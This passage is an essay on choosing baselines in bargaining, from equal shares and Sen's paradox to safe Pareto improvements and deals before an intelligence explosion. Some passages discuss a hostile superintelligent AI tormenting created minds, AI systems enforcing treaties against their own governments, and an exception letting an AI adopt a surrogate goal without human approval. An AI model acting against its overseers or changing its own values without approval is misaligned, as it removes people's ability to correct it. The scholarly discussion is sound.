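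Part of the appeal of equal shares may come from how customs develop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which pairs of people each claim a third, a half or two thirds of a good, and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. Claims that do well become more common. Of 10,000 runs from random starting points, 62 per cent ended with everybody claiming half, and most of the others ended with a mixture of greedy and modest claimants. This helps to explain why half is such a familiar answer, but a custom can spread without being fair. Skyrms's claimants are also interchangeable and can't revise their claims in response to what others ask for, so a party with a stronger position might well fare differently.

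Who gains from an equal baseline depends on how quickly each party's wants are satisfied. Suppose there are 100 units of land. A wants a nature reserve of 10 units and has no use for more, while B wants as much land as possible. If power alone would give A 5 units and B 95, A stays at 5 because it has nothing to offer B for the other 5 it wants. If each starts with 50, A keeps 10 and an efficient agreement gives the other 40 to B. Equal division therefore doubles A's reserve and leaves B with 90 units instead of 95.

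An essay in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), written with Fin Moorhouse, reaches a similar conclusion about the long-term future. Giving even a small fraction of all resources to views that are easily satisfied could bring about a future that is nearly ideal by the standards of many of those views. Trade helps much less when two parties both want ever more resources, but for different purposes. In one example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, whose values look closer to hers, because no act of worship serves both gods. Between parties like Annie and Bob, the outcome depends almost entirely on how much each controls before they trade. Moving from a 95–5 baseline to an equal one would then take 45 units from the first party and give them to the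 second.

Equal division can also give a party with modest wants a lot of influence over how others behave. Suppose A objects to cruelty to animals anywhere, and ending it on B's land would leave B worse off by the equivalent of 20 units. From the equal baseline, A can offer its 40 spare units in return. Both gain, since B ends up with 90 − 20 = 70 instead of 50. From the 95–5 baseline, B would refuse because A could offer at most 5 units.

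There may be fewer such parties in a very rich society. MacAskill suggests that as people grow richer, they may shift their attention to whichever of their wants take longest to satisfy, and that reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI may lead more of them to values that more resources can always further.

Equal shares also don't limit how people use what they own. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, could threaten to mistreat many of them on her own land unless Bob, who does care, hands over part of his. The essay estimates that if people carried out such threats, and 1 per cent of all resources went into producing the worst possible things, the future would lose about 2 percentage points of its value, assuming bad things counted the same as good ones. If bad things counted 100 times as much, the future would be worse than nothing. An equal baseline therefore needs a further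 rule about what people may do to each other, or about which of their wishes count.

### Preferences about other people

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even a very small set of personal rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one outcome to another if everybody does. In his example, there are two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The possible outcomes are that Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

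- Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.
- Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because it would do him good. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody does.

If Prude has a right to decide whether he reads it, "nobody" beats "Prude". If Lewd has the same right, "Lewd" beats "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto principle "Prude" beats "Lewd". Each outcome loses to another, so no choice respects both men's rights and the Pareto principle.

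If Lewd and Prude both exercise their rights, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. From that baseline, it is a Pareto improvement for Prude to read the book, which he hates, and for Lewd, who would enjoy it, to give it up. If a right serves only as a baseline, its owner can trade it away, and both men would do so because each cares so much about what the other reads. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with the trade, as long as it is voluntary. Others think it gives too much weight to interfering preferences. The second view has more force when the bargain is imagined, because nobody has actually agreed to it.

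Leaving out the interfering preferences removes the conflict. If Prude's and Lewd's wishes count only for their own reading, they no longer agree that Prude should be the one to read the book. Lewd reads it, and they have nothing left to bargain over.

John Harsanyi, a utilitarian and game theorist, excluded a narrower set of preferences. In a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour, he argued that preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice should not count when we add up people's preferences. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill can't oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. The hostile person remains a full member of the moral community in every other respect.

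In the example of nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes, this exclusion would cut the fanatic's share from 11 cakes to 2. He would keep the same claim to cake as everybody else and lose only his influence over what the heretics eat.

Harsanyi's list is harder to apply to somebody like Bob, who thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. Bob would deny that he is malicious, because he thinks he is asking for justice. An arbitrator has to reject Bob's moral view before calling his request malicious.

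Cederborg's rule partly avoids that judgement because it depends on whom a preference is about. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes the rule as a repair to the parliament of delegates. Under the rule, an AI takes account of a preference about Steve only if the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI counting it. Everyone gets the same protection. A fanatic's delegate can still vote, but the AI ignores the fanatic's wish to see heretics suffer, so the heretics' delegates no longer have to make concessions in response to a threat of punishment.

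Cederborg's argument for the rule starts from the premise that a superintelligent AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find a way round almost any restriction, so what matters most to Steve is what the AI wants for him. In a system that serves billions of people, his vote on that question is negligible unless the design gives him a special say. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that such a say is necessary for a safe design, though not sufficient, and that it is incompatible with an AI that simply does what a group wants. In the paper's example, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the sort of person who enjoys it. Everybody else would like him to change, they all feel equally strongly, and nobody disagrees about anything else or has any views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants must alter Dave's personality, while one that gives him a real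 say over preferences about him leaves him alone.

The rule shifts influence from people with strong views about how others should live to the people those views concern. How far it does so depends on the wording, and both halves leave room for dispute. Suppose Dave's neighbours want him to stop because they believe he is damaging his joints. The first half of the rule counts their preference, whether or not Dave agrees, because it is concern for his well-being. An inquisitor who sincerely believes that pain will save a heretic's soul might claim the same exemption. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading of "well-being" to exclude the torturers. That seems right for the fanatics in the original example, who want heretics to suffer because they think heretics deserve it, but the inquisitor is harder to exclude.

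It may also be unclear whom a preference is about. Bob could say that his preference is about the character of the AI that rules the world, not any particular heretic. The rule also excludes some preferences that most people consider respectable. For example, it excludes the wish that an unrepentant murderer go to prison, unless prison would be good for the murderer.

### Boundaries as the fallback

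We could sort actions instead of preferences. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in a series of posts beginning in 2022 that utility theory lacks the concept of a boundary. He means whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, skin, a fence or a national border. Boundaries could supply the fallback that bargaining theory leaves open. If two parties can't agree, each stays on its own side, and they measure their gains from there. The ability to attack doesn't improve anyone's baseline, because an attack crosses a boundary. A baker may still keep his bread until somebody pays for it, since refusing to trade crosses no boundary. Such refusals were hard to allow under the ROSE value.

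This works well where the boundaries are clear, but it isn't obvious what staying on one's own side means for the two musicians. The trumpet's sound passes through the wall, which suggests that silence is the fallback and that Luke should get 26 evenings. But Matthew is playing in his own flat, and stopping him means controlling what he does there. The economist Ronald Coase made this point in 1960 about a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. The noise harmed the doctor, and banning it would harm the confectioner, so the law had to decide which harm to prevent. The villages at the lake have a similar problem, because fish don't belong to either shore until somebody catches them.

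Cederborg replies that even if everyone agrees where the boundaries are, an AI trying to hurt Steve can leave him untouched and harm what he cares about. The lesser punishment in the argument about fanatics is an example. The AI creates new minds that a heretic can't help caring about and torments them, without necessarily touching the heretic's body or property. To rule this out, Steve's boundary would have to cover everything that matters to him, and it would then overlap with everyone else's. Cederborg therefore thinks a formal theory of boundaries needs a counterpart to the rule about preferences.

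The reply is strongest against an AI that has taken on somebody's hostile wishes. Ordinary countries or companies bargaining with each other can't create minds to torment, and a fallback of mutual non-interference removes most of the threats they could make.

### How much of the answer the baseline contains

All these proposals share the weakness that any efficient division can be reached by using that division as the baseline. Somebody who thinks Luke should have 30 evenings can declare that he is entitled to 30, and every standard rule will then give him 30. If the parties disagree about what is fair, they can have the same disagreement about the baseline, and the bargaining theory does not help them resolve it.

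Arguing about the baseline instead of the outcome sometimes narrows the dispute. Two musicians who each want every evening are 43 evenings apart. If they agree on Braithwaite's rule and argue only about whether the fallback is noise or silence, they are 9 evenings apart. How much the dispute narrows depends on how much of the total the baseline already assigns. If the baseline assigns everything, as a list of who owns each evening does, the dispute about it is as large as the dispute about the outcome.

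People can often agree on part of a baseline even when they disagree about the whole distribution. Almost everybody now accepts that a slave owner's baseline shouldn't include the value of his slaves, including people who disagree about taxes, inheritance and land. An arbitrator can remove that value and leave the rest of the baseline unchanged. Entitlements are also general rules, so people who claim one have to accept it when it hurts them. If Matthew claims a right to make as much noise as he likes at home, he has to grant the same right to the drummer upstairs.

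A forecast also involves moral judgement, because somebody has to decide whether to forecast a delay, a breakdown or a war, and whether the parties' power in that situation should count. Philosophers make similar judgements when they choose a bargaining rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers think any theory that relies on one particular scale for people's utilities, as Braithwaite's does, has built moral judgements into the scale. An arbitrator who says "Luke has a right to quiet" at least makes a claim that Matthew can dispute.

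Stipulating a baseline doesn't make powerful parties accept it. If they can gain more by robbery than from the deal, someone has to stop the robbery first. An imaginary bargain, such as one between moral theories in a person's head, avoids this problem because no party can leave. But if the bargain is about what a powerful AI should do, the people who build the AI can refuse to use the baseline.

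## Keeping the outcome the parties already expect as the baseline

Parties who can't agree on a fair baseline can leave that question open, start from whatever would have happened otherwise, and improve it for everyone. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) first formalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

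The method is useful when parties disagree about what would happen without a deal. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and each expects to get 60 because it thinks the other will back down. No split gives both of them 60, so none is a Pareto improvement on both forecasts. Asking them what they expect may not help, because each has a reason to claim that it expects its favourite outcome (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*). But if neither backs down and they fight, both would have preferred a less harmful way to settle the matter, and they can agree on one in advance.

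### Replacing a fight with something cheaper

Suppose each agent can demand either 60 or 40. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 60, they fight and get nothing. Before bargaining, they agree that if both demand 60, they will replace the fight with something that leaves each with 20, such as simulating the fight and accepting the result.

| Demands (A, B) | Payoffs with a fight | Payoffs with the substitute |
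|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| 60, 60 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |

Nobody does worse in any row, so the agents don't have to predict which row they will end up in. But this comparison assumes that they make the same demands as before, so they also promise to bargain as if a clash still left them with nothing.

If an agent thinks the other will demand 40 with probability q, it expects 60q from demanding 60 and is certain to get 40 from demanding 40, so it demands 60 if q is above 2/3. The promise keeps the value of a clash at 0 in this calculation, so neither agent's demand changes, and neither gains or loses bargaining power.

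If an agent counted the substitute at its true value, demanding 60 would be worth 60q + 20(1 − q), which is more than 40 whenever q is above 1/2. Suppose A knows there is a 60 per cent chance that B will demand 40. With a fight as the alternative, A demands 40, and B gets 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 on average. With the substitute but no promise, A demands 60, and B's average falls to 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 32, so B would have done better to refuse the substitute.

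If both agents become bolder, they can lose the whole benefit. The next table uses the equilibrium in which each agent randomises so that the other is indifferent between its two demands.

| | Chance that an agent demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Each agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 33% | 11% | 40 |
| Substitute, same demands | 33% | 11% | 42.2 |
| Substitute, bolder demands | 50% | 25% | 40 |

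In the last row, clashes are cheaper but more than twice as common, and the agents are back where they started.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) distinguishes two conditions that making "the same demands" could refer to. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other party had not joined the agreement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other party would not join.

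Suppose an agent expects every party to join and so decides to demand 60 from all of them, including any that stay out. If it had known that a particular party would stay out, it would have demanded only 50. The agent meets the first condition but not the second, and its higher demand could cause a real fight with a party that never agreed to the substitute. DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents need to meet the second condition.

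### Making the promise believable

An agent that can win by becoming bolder needs a way to show that it won't. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the parties send representatives to bargain for them. The parties can jointly tell the representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value outcomes differently than the parties do. In the example, they would tell the representatives to value a clash at 0. The representatives could then bargain as hard as they like using those values.

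This relies on the assumption, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally, that people play games with the same structure in the same way once we remove actions that are always worse than some alternative. The assumption is reasonable if the representatives treat their instructions as the whole problem, but less secure if they know the numbers are artificial and suspect that the other side's representative will ignore them.

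Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid artificial values by using "token games". The players commit to particular actions and side payments for each combination of meaningless labels, then choose between the labels. In one example, they replace every payoff v in a game of Chicken with 0.5v + 2.5. Each driver then gets −2 instead of −9 from a crash and 4 instead of 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 instead of 1, while the other still gets 5. Since the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, the new game has the same structure as the old one, and the players have no reason to change how they play. The extra utility comes from an outcome that one driver would never have chosen without the side payment.

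This wouldn't work for the agents dividing 100. The outcomes (60, 40) and (40, 60) already divide the full 100, so neither can be improved for both agents. A rescaling that leaves 40 and 60 unchanged also leaves 0 unchanged, so a clash must still be worth 0.

However, Sauerberg and Oesterheld have another scheme that would work if the agents can transfer utility to an outsider. The agents agree never to fight and to give the outsider whatever their demands would have wasted, which is all 100 units after a clash and 20 units if both demand 40. In the randomised equilibrium, the right to receive these units is worth 100/9 + 20 × 4/9 = 20 on average. If an outsider pays 20 for it in advance, each agent's average payoff rises from 40 to 50. A clash still leaves the agents with only the money they already have, so they have no reason to demand more. The outsider must not be able to influence the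 bargaining, and the agents must make no other commitments before the sale. They also shouldn't see the price until after the bargaining, since one agent could learn from it what the market expects the other to do.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed an earlier method, the surrogate goal, in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first wrote about it publicly in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent that expects threats gives its successor a new goal that the agent itself doesn't care about. The successor gives in to threats against the new goal as readily as to threats against the old one. If somebody carries out a threat against the new goal, the original agent loses nothing it valued.

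The threatener needs a reason to switch to threatening the new goal, so carrying out that threat must cost it slightly less. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) notes that this worsens the target's bargaining position. Suppose a fully credible threat would cost the target 10 and the threatener 4. Under the Nash solution, the target pays (10 − 4)/2 = 3 to avoid it. If threatening the new goal costs the threatener only 2, the payment rises to 4. The shift is negligible if the difference in cost is tiny, but the method doesn't preserve bargaining power exactly.

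### The Pareto meet minimum

So far, the parties have set up the improvement together. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when each party would choose one independently. In its model, each party submits a program that can read the other program's code before acting. A program may include a renegotiation step. Such a program first bargains as it would have without that step. If the result is inefficient, it compares its list of outcomes it would accept instead with the other program's list, and the programs carry out an outcome on both lists.

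The Pareto meet minimum gives each party the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their principals. The first time slot gives payoffs of (3, 1), the second (1, 3) and the third (1, 1), while not meeting gives (0, 0). The efficient outcomes are the first two slots and lotteries between them. Each principal's lowest payoff among these outcomes is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1).

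The theorem concerns any situation where each party does what is best given its own beliefs, which may be mistaken, but somebody ends up below their Pareto meet minimum. It states that each party would be at least as happy with a modified program, and that if they all use the modified programs, everyone gets at least their minimum. Nobody is then worse off than if they had given in completely. In the scheduling example, the proof works roughly as follows:

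1. Suppose each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, so there is no meeting.
2. The first assistant adds fallbacks that give the second principal exactly 1 and its own principal between 1 and 3.
3. The second assistant can't gain by bargaining harder to get one of these, because its principal could have had 1 just by giving in.
4. If the second assistant accepts none of them, nothing changes. If it accepts one, the first principal gets at least 1 instead of 0.
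5. The second assistant reasons in the same way and adds fallbacks that give the first principal exactly 1. The two lists overlap at (1, 1).

The first assistant might not want to add a coin toss between the two favourite slots, worth (2, 2), because the second assistant could then refuse (3, 1), which it might otherwise have accepted, in the hope of getting the coin toss. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that because of incentives like this, the theorem can't in general guarantee more than the Pareto meet minimum.

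The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The parties know each other's payoffs and can read each other's programs exactly.
- They commit themselves independently of each other.
- Each party is certain that others won't punish it for using renegotiation or for adding the fallbacks in step 2.
- If the lists come to share more outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the current result, the rule for choosing between them doesn't make anyone worse off.
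- A party that is indifferent about adding fallbacks adds them.

The assumption about punishment is the most doubtful. DiGiovanni's agenda mentions that a party might bargain harder against anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements, without looking at the details of their program. It also reports a flaw in the published algorithm, which offers its fallback even to a party that has become more aggressive in renegotiation. Making the offer conditional should fix this, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed this formally.

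The theorem doesn't guarantee the 20 units each from the earlier example. If the agents could divide the 100 units in any way, each agent's worst efficient outcome would be a split that gives it nothing, so the Pareto meet minimum would be (0, 0), the same as a fight. But if a fight left each agent with −50, the theorem would raise this to at least 0. The guarantee is therefore most valuable when conflict is worse than surrender. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of mutually assured destruction in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, strategies that meet the theorem's conditions avoid annihilation.

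### Choosing between safe improvements

There may be many safe improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to use. Macé and colleagues imagine two countries, A and B, that would go to war over a territory. They could hold a lottery instead, with A's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. But B might accept only a coin toss.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 units to each country, A would win a war with 80 per cent probability, and each side would lose 15 units by fighting. War is worth 65 to A and 5 to B, so both countries prefer a lottery to war if it gives A between a 65 and a 95 per cent chance. A coin toss is outside that range, so A would rather fight. Even within the range, they can disagree about how to divide the 30 units they would save by avoiding war, and if they insist on different lotteries, they go to war.

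The parties again face a bargaining problem, with war as the disagreement point. They have less to argue about than before, because the range of acceptable lotteries covers only the losses they avoid by not fighting. The Nash solution would give A an 80 per cent chance here, but B might object to that rule just as it objected to the lottery.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often such disagreements arise in 350,000 randomly generated two-player games, where each player had three to nine actions. The last two columns cover only the games in which the players had to bargain over which improvement to use.

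| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Games where only one player can gain | Games where players must bargain | A player's gain under the other's favourite, as a share of its best | A player's gain under the Nash solution, as a share of its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives with different utilities | 6% | 0% | 0.2% | 46% | 82% |
| Token game | 9% | 1% | 3% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with side payments | 46% | 33% | 8% | 9% | 62% |

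Side payments make safe improvements much more common, but they also make the choice between them more contentious, because a larger payment to one player comes at the other's expense. These percentages describe games with random payoffs, and real conflicts may have a different structure. The researchers also assumed that both players knew what each improvement was worth to the other. In practice, that value depends on what each player expects to happen without the improvement, and players have a reason to misreport those expectations.

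The parties may also have a better option than any of the available safe improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk summarises this objection by Oesterheld, who calls it a gap in the theory's justification. If an improvement is better than one set of original strategies, the parties should prefer it to those strategies, but they might do better still with a strategy from outside the set. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by allowing almost any program as the original strategy.

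### Whether AI systems would use them

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on when failure could be catastrophic. Being good at other tasks may not make a system careful about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and an early mistake could be irreversible. For instance, two AI systems might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of the same resource before either can check what the other has done. If they allowed no fallback, the successors would have to fight.

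Developers could also rule out the option by accident. As a sensible precaution against misaligned AI, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. But if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans, and expects it to add very little risk. A developer might still worry about letting the system judge when the exception applies.

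The agenda plans to test whether current models:

- recommend commitments that rule out safe improvements, including when a user asks for such commitments
- overlook a safe improvement when it is clearly advisable
- misunderstand the definition or make clear mistakes about other parties' incentives
- express too much confidence about unsettled questions in the theory
- make high-stakes decisions without first looking for relevant information.

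The researchers plan to start with ordinary conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents and to simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy. They will also try simple remedies, such as giving the model reading material on the subject.

There are few results so far. The agenda links to one preliminary example and reports informally that current models help with some conceptual tasks but mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. Unpublished work suggests the theorem may not need the parties to commit independently, but DiGiovanni wants to check this more carefully. These results don't show how often AI systems would miss a safe improvement in a real negotiation. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and that today's models may be a poor guide to later ones.

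### Who gains influence

A safe Pareto improvement that leaves demands unchanged also leaves the distribution of power as it was. In the territorial dispute, A has an 80 per cent chance of getting the land whether the countries fight or draw lots, which makes the lottery easier for A to accept. Drawing lots saves each country 15 units, and neither has to concede that the other deserves the land.

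However, the lottery doesn't account for any rightful claim B may have to the land. An entitlement-based baseline might give B half the territory or all of it, but A would rather fight than accept less than 65. So B may have good reason to sign, even if it considers the terms unjust.

The method also still rewards parties for being able to hurt others. Because they bargain as if a fight would do as much damage as before, they can win the same concessions by threatening war. A country that acquires a better weapon before the agreement can keep any extra concessions it could have demanded by threatening to use it. A threat-point baseline has the same problem, although this method reduces the damage if talks fail.

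A safe improvement also doesn't have to divide its gains fairly. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments, only one player could gain in 71 per cent of the games where token games with side payments offered an improvement. In one of their examples, a version of Chicken, the first driver gets 6 for daring while the second swerves, and the second gets 5 for daring while the first swerves. The best safe improvement with side payments raises the first driver's payoff in three of the four outcomes and never raises the second driver's, though the second driver has no self-interested reason to object.

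## Fixing the baseline before or after the parties know their power

A safe Pareto improvement takes each party's power as it is when they sign. But power changes, and a state that could win a contest next year has a chance to bargain with today that will be gone if it loses. The parties therefore also have to decide when to measure the baseline.

### A contest with odds of 60 to 40

Suppose two states, A and B, are heading for a winner-takes-all contest. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and B has 40 per cent. Each state's utility is the square root of its share, so winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Before the contest, the disagreement point is the gamble, which is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. This disagreement point works like the random dictator baseline, except that the states' strength determines the chances.

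If A gets a share x, the Nash product is

(√x − 0.6) × (√(1 − x) − 0.4),

which is largest at about x = 0.61. So a deal made before the contest gives A 61 per cent and B 39 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives almost the same split, and the egalitarian solution gives 64:36.

Now suppose they wait, and A wins. A's disagreement payoff is 1 and B's is 0. Any share for B would leave A worse off, and B has nothing to offer in return, so A keeps everything.

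Both states prefer the early deal because they have diminishing returns. A certain 36 per cent is worth 0.6 to A, the same as the gamble, and a certain 16 per cent is worth 0.4 to B, also the same as the gamble. That leaves 48 per cent of the total to bargain over. The next table shows the same calculation for other utilities.

| Utility of a share s | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Left to bargain over |
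|---|---|---|---|
| s (linear) | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| s to the power 3/4 | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Square root of s | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| Fourth root of s | 13% | 3% | 84% |

With linear utility, both states value a 60:40 split exactly as much as the contest, so they gain nothing by settling early unless the contest would destroy something. In every other row, the Nash solution gives A about 61 per cent. The odds therefore largely determine the split, while the rate of diminishing returns determines how much the states want a deal.

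### Which rules make everyone want to settle early

The states may also get news before the contest. Suppose that next month they will learn that A's chance is either 80 or 40 per cent, with equal probability. If they wait for the news, the Nash solution will give A either 82 or 39 per cent. A values that prospect as much as a guaranteed 59 per cent, and B values it as much as a guaranteed 36 per cent, so both do better by agreeing to a 61:39 split today.

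Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, generalized this into a condition called disagreement point concavity. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, explain that under this condition every party is at least as happy to settle now, based on expected payoffs, as to wait until the uncertainty is over.

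The egalitarian solution always meets the condition. Suppose there are two equally likely fallbacks. If the parties wait to learn which one applies, they will reach an agreement that gives each of them a gain of 2 over the first or 4 over the second. They could instead toss a coin between those two agreements today, which would give each of them an average gain of 3 over the average fallback. The egalitarian solution picks the largest equal gain available, so using it today gives everyone at least 3.

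The Nash solution can fail. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 tonnes of water and value every tonne equally. A's tank holds 6 tonnes, and beyond that A wastes 3 tonnes for every extra tonne it stores. If they don't agree, B gets nothing and A gets either 0 or 4 tonnes, depending on a court ruling that could go either way.

| | Nash solution (A, B) | Egalitarian solution (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling gives A 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
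| Ruling gives A 4 | 6, 4 | 6.4, 2.4 |
| Average if they wait | 5.5, 4.5 | 5.7, 3.7 |
| Settling now, with A's fallback at 2 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |

Under the Nash solution, B would rather wait, because A's expected fallback of 2 is already enough to fill its tank. A better ruling for A can't raise A's share, but a worse one would lower it. B would also slightly prefer to wait under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. An arbitrator who wants everybody to sign early therefore has a reason to equalise gains, but must then choose an exchange rate between the parties' utilities.

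The Nash solution does meet some weaker conditions. In *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, Chun (2021) uses such conditions to derive a family of rules that includes both the Nash and egalitarian solutions.

Cautious parties might judge a rule by the smallest gain it could give them. In the example with the news, the Nash solution gives A its smaller gain if A's chance turns out to be 80 per cent, and gives B its smaller gain if that chance is 40 per cent. The parties could raise both minimum gains by promising A slightly more in the first case and B slightly more in the second. Bossert and Peters show that an efficient rule prevents such trades only if all the parties' gains rise and fall together, as they do under the egalitarian solution.

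Waiting can cause another problem if each party learns its own strength and keeps it secret. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) shows that when the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line or the parties' fallbacks are independent, any procedure that gives a party a higher expected payoff for having a better fallback must sometimes produce an inefficient outcome. Parties that settle while they share the same uncertainty avoid this problem.

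Parties who aren't ready for a final deal can sign an interim one that protects them if the talks collapse. But they may not know how much there will eventually be to divide, and a badly chosen interim deal could tilt the final one. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) shows that rules keeping the parties' gains in fixed proportions avoid this. Any interim deal in the same proportions is a step towards the final agreement, however large the total turns out to be. The parties don't have to agree on how likely a larger total is.

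### Deals before an intelligence explosion

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly speed up technological progress. It discusses three kinds of deal that the parties must make before they know how things will turn out:

- Deals about relative shares, such as two great powers promising each other part of whatever either gains.
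- Deals about the size of the total, in which people who don't mind risk insure people who do.
- Deals about moral questions, in which people who would care more about having resources if some moral view proved correct buy a larger share in that case.

In Forethought's main example, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If each country is equally likely to win, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would be far better off agreeing to take 5,000 each.

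The middle column below gives Forethought's figures for the surplus, which is what remains after each country gets the least it would accept. The last column is a new calculation using the Nash solution.

| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus, as a share of the total | US share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 88% |
| 95% | 37% | 94% |
| 99% | 9% | 98% |

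The surplus shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. Forethought argues that both countries should therefore want to make a deal early, even if one is already ahead. If they both judge the evidence rationally, they can't expect the odds to move in any particular direction. But a move away from even odds would reduce the surplus more than an equally likely move towards them would increase it, so the surplus falls over time on average. The leader might hold out if the countries always split the surplus in the same way, but the weaker country could then offer a larger share today and still do better than by waiting.

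This argument assumes that the countries agree on the odds, but with logarithmic utility they could be very overconfident and still reach a deal. Both would accept an equal split even if each thought it had a 92 per cent chance of winning. With square-root utility, the limit would be 71 per cent, and with linear utility any overconfidence would prevent an equal split. So the case for an early deal depends heavily on whether governments care as little about the difference between half of everything and all of it as logarithmic utility implies.

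Forethought also argues that shared control would leave room for different values and later trade between them, whereas a single ruler could impose one set of values on everyone. But a bargain between the two countries most likely to win would only exchange their own chances of winning for shares of control. A country with no chance of winning would get nothing unless one of them needed its consent or cared about it.

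### Enforcement and regret

No authority stands above the United States and China, and whichever pulled ahead would be tempted to break the deal. Forethought discusses several remedies:

- The two countries could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, provided that neither can win with a single move. A country might still build the decisive technology in secret.
- They could give AI systems the job of enforcing the terms, even against the governments that built them. Each country would need to check that the other's system really does this.
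- They could jointly build an independent force strong enough to punish either side, or merge some of their institutions, as European countries have done.
- They could make a temporary deal and renegotiate later. The new terms would then reflect their power at that time, and they might race to improve their positions before the old deal expired.

Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

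A smaller deal would be easier to keep and may still be worth a lot. Suppose A and B, with their 60:40 odds and square-root utilities, agree to split only a tenth of the total, 61:39, and let the winner of the contest take the rest. If A wins, it has to give up only 3.9 per cent of the total instead of 39. B gets 3.9 per cent if it loses and 93.9 per cent if it wins, so its expected utility rises from 0.4 to 0.51, compared with 0.63 under the full deal. A also gets nearly half of its full gain. When returns diminish this quickly, most of the benefit comes from not ending up with nothing.

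The deal could also be a mistake from the start. A party might later realise that its reasoning was poor even given what it knew at the time, which is different from regretting insurance it turned out not to need. A country or a person might give up distant resources because they can't imagine wanting them, then find a use for them after years of reflection. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth, but most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

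Forethought suggests several safeguards, such as testing whether people understand a deal before they sign it, or limiting what anyone can stake to perhaps 10 per cent of their future claim. The parties could also let a future AI model they agree on cancel the deal if it judges that the deal was unwise when made. This last safeguard needs care, because a party that loses will want to call the deal a mistake.

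In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib doubt that it matters much who gets the resources first. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most, and democracies can tax the rich or break up monopolies. This is a good argument against dividing up the far future in detail today. However, a first owner who sells resources is paid for them, so an early advantage can last in another form. The argument also relies on a government strong enough to restrain the largest owners, and a state that had won everything would face no such government.

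### Moral views that don't know how much influence they will have

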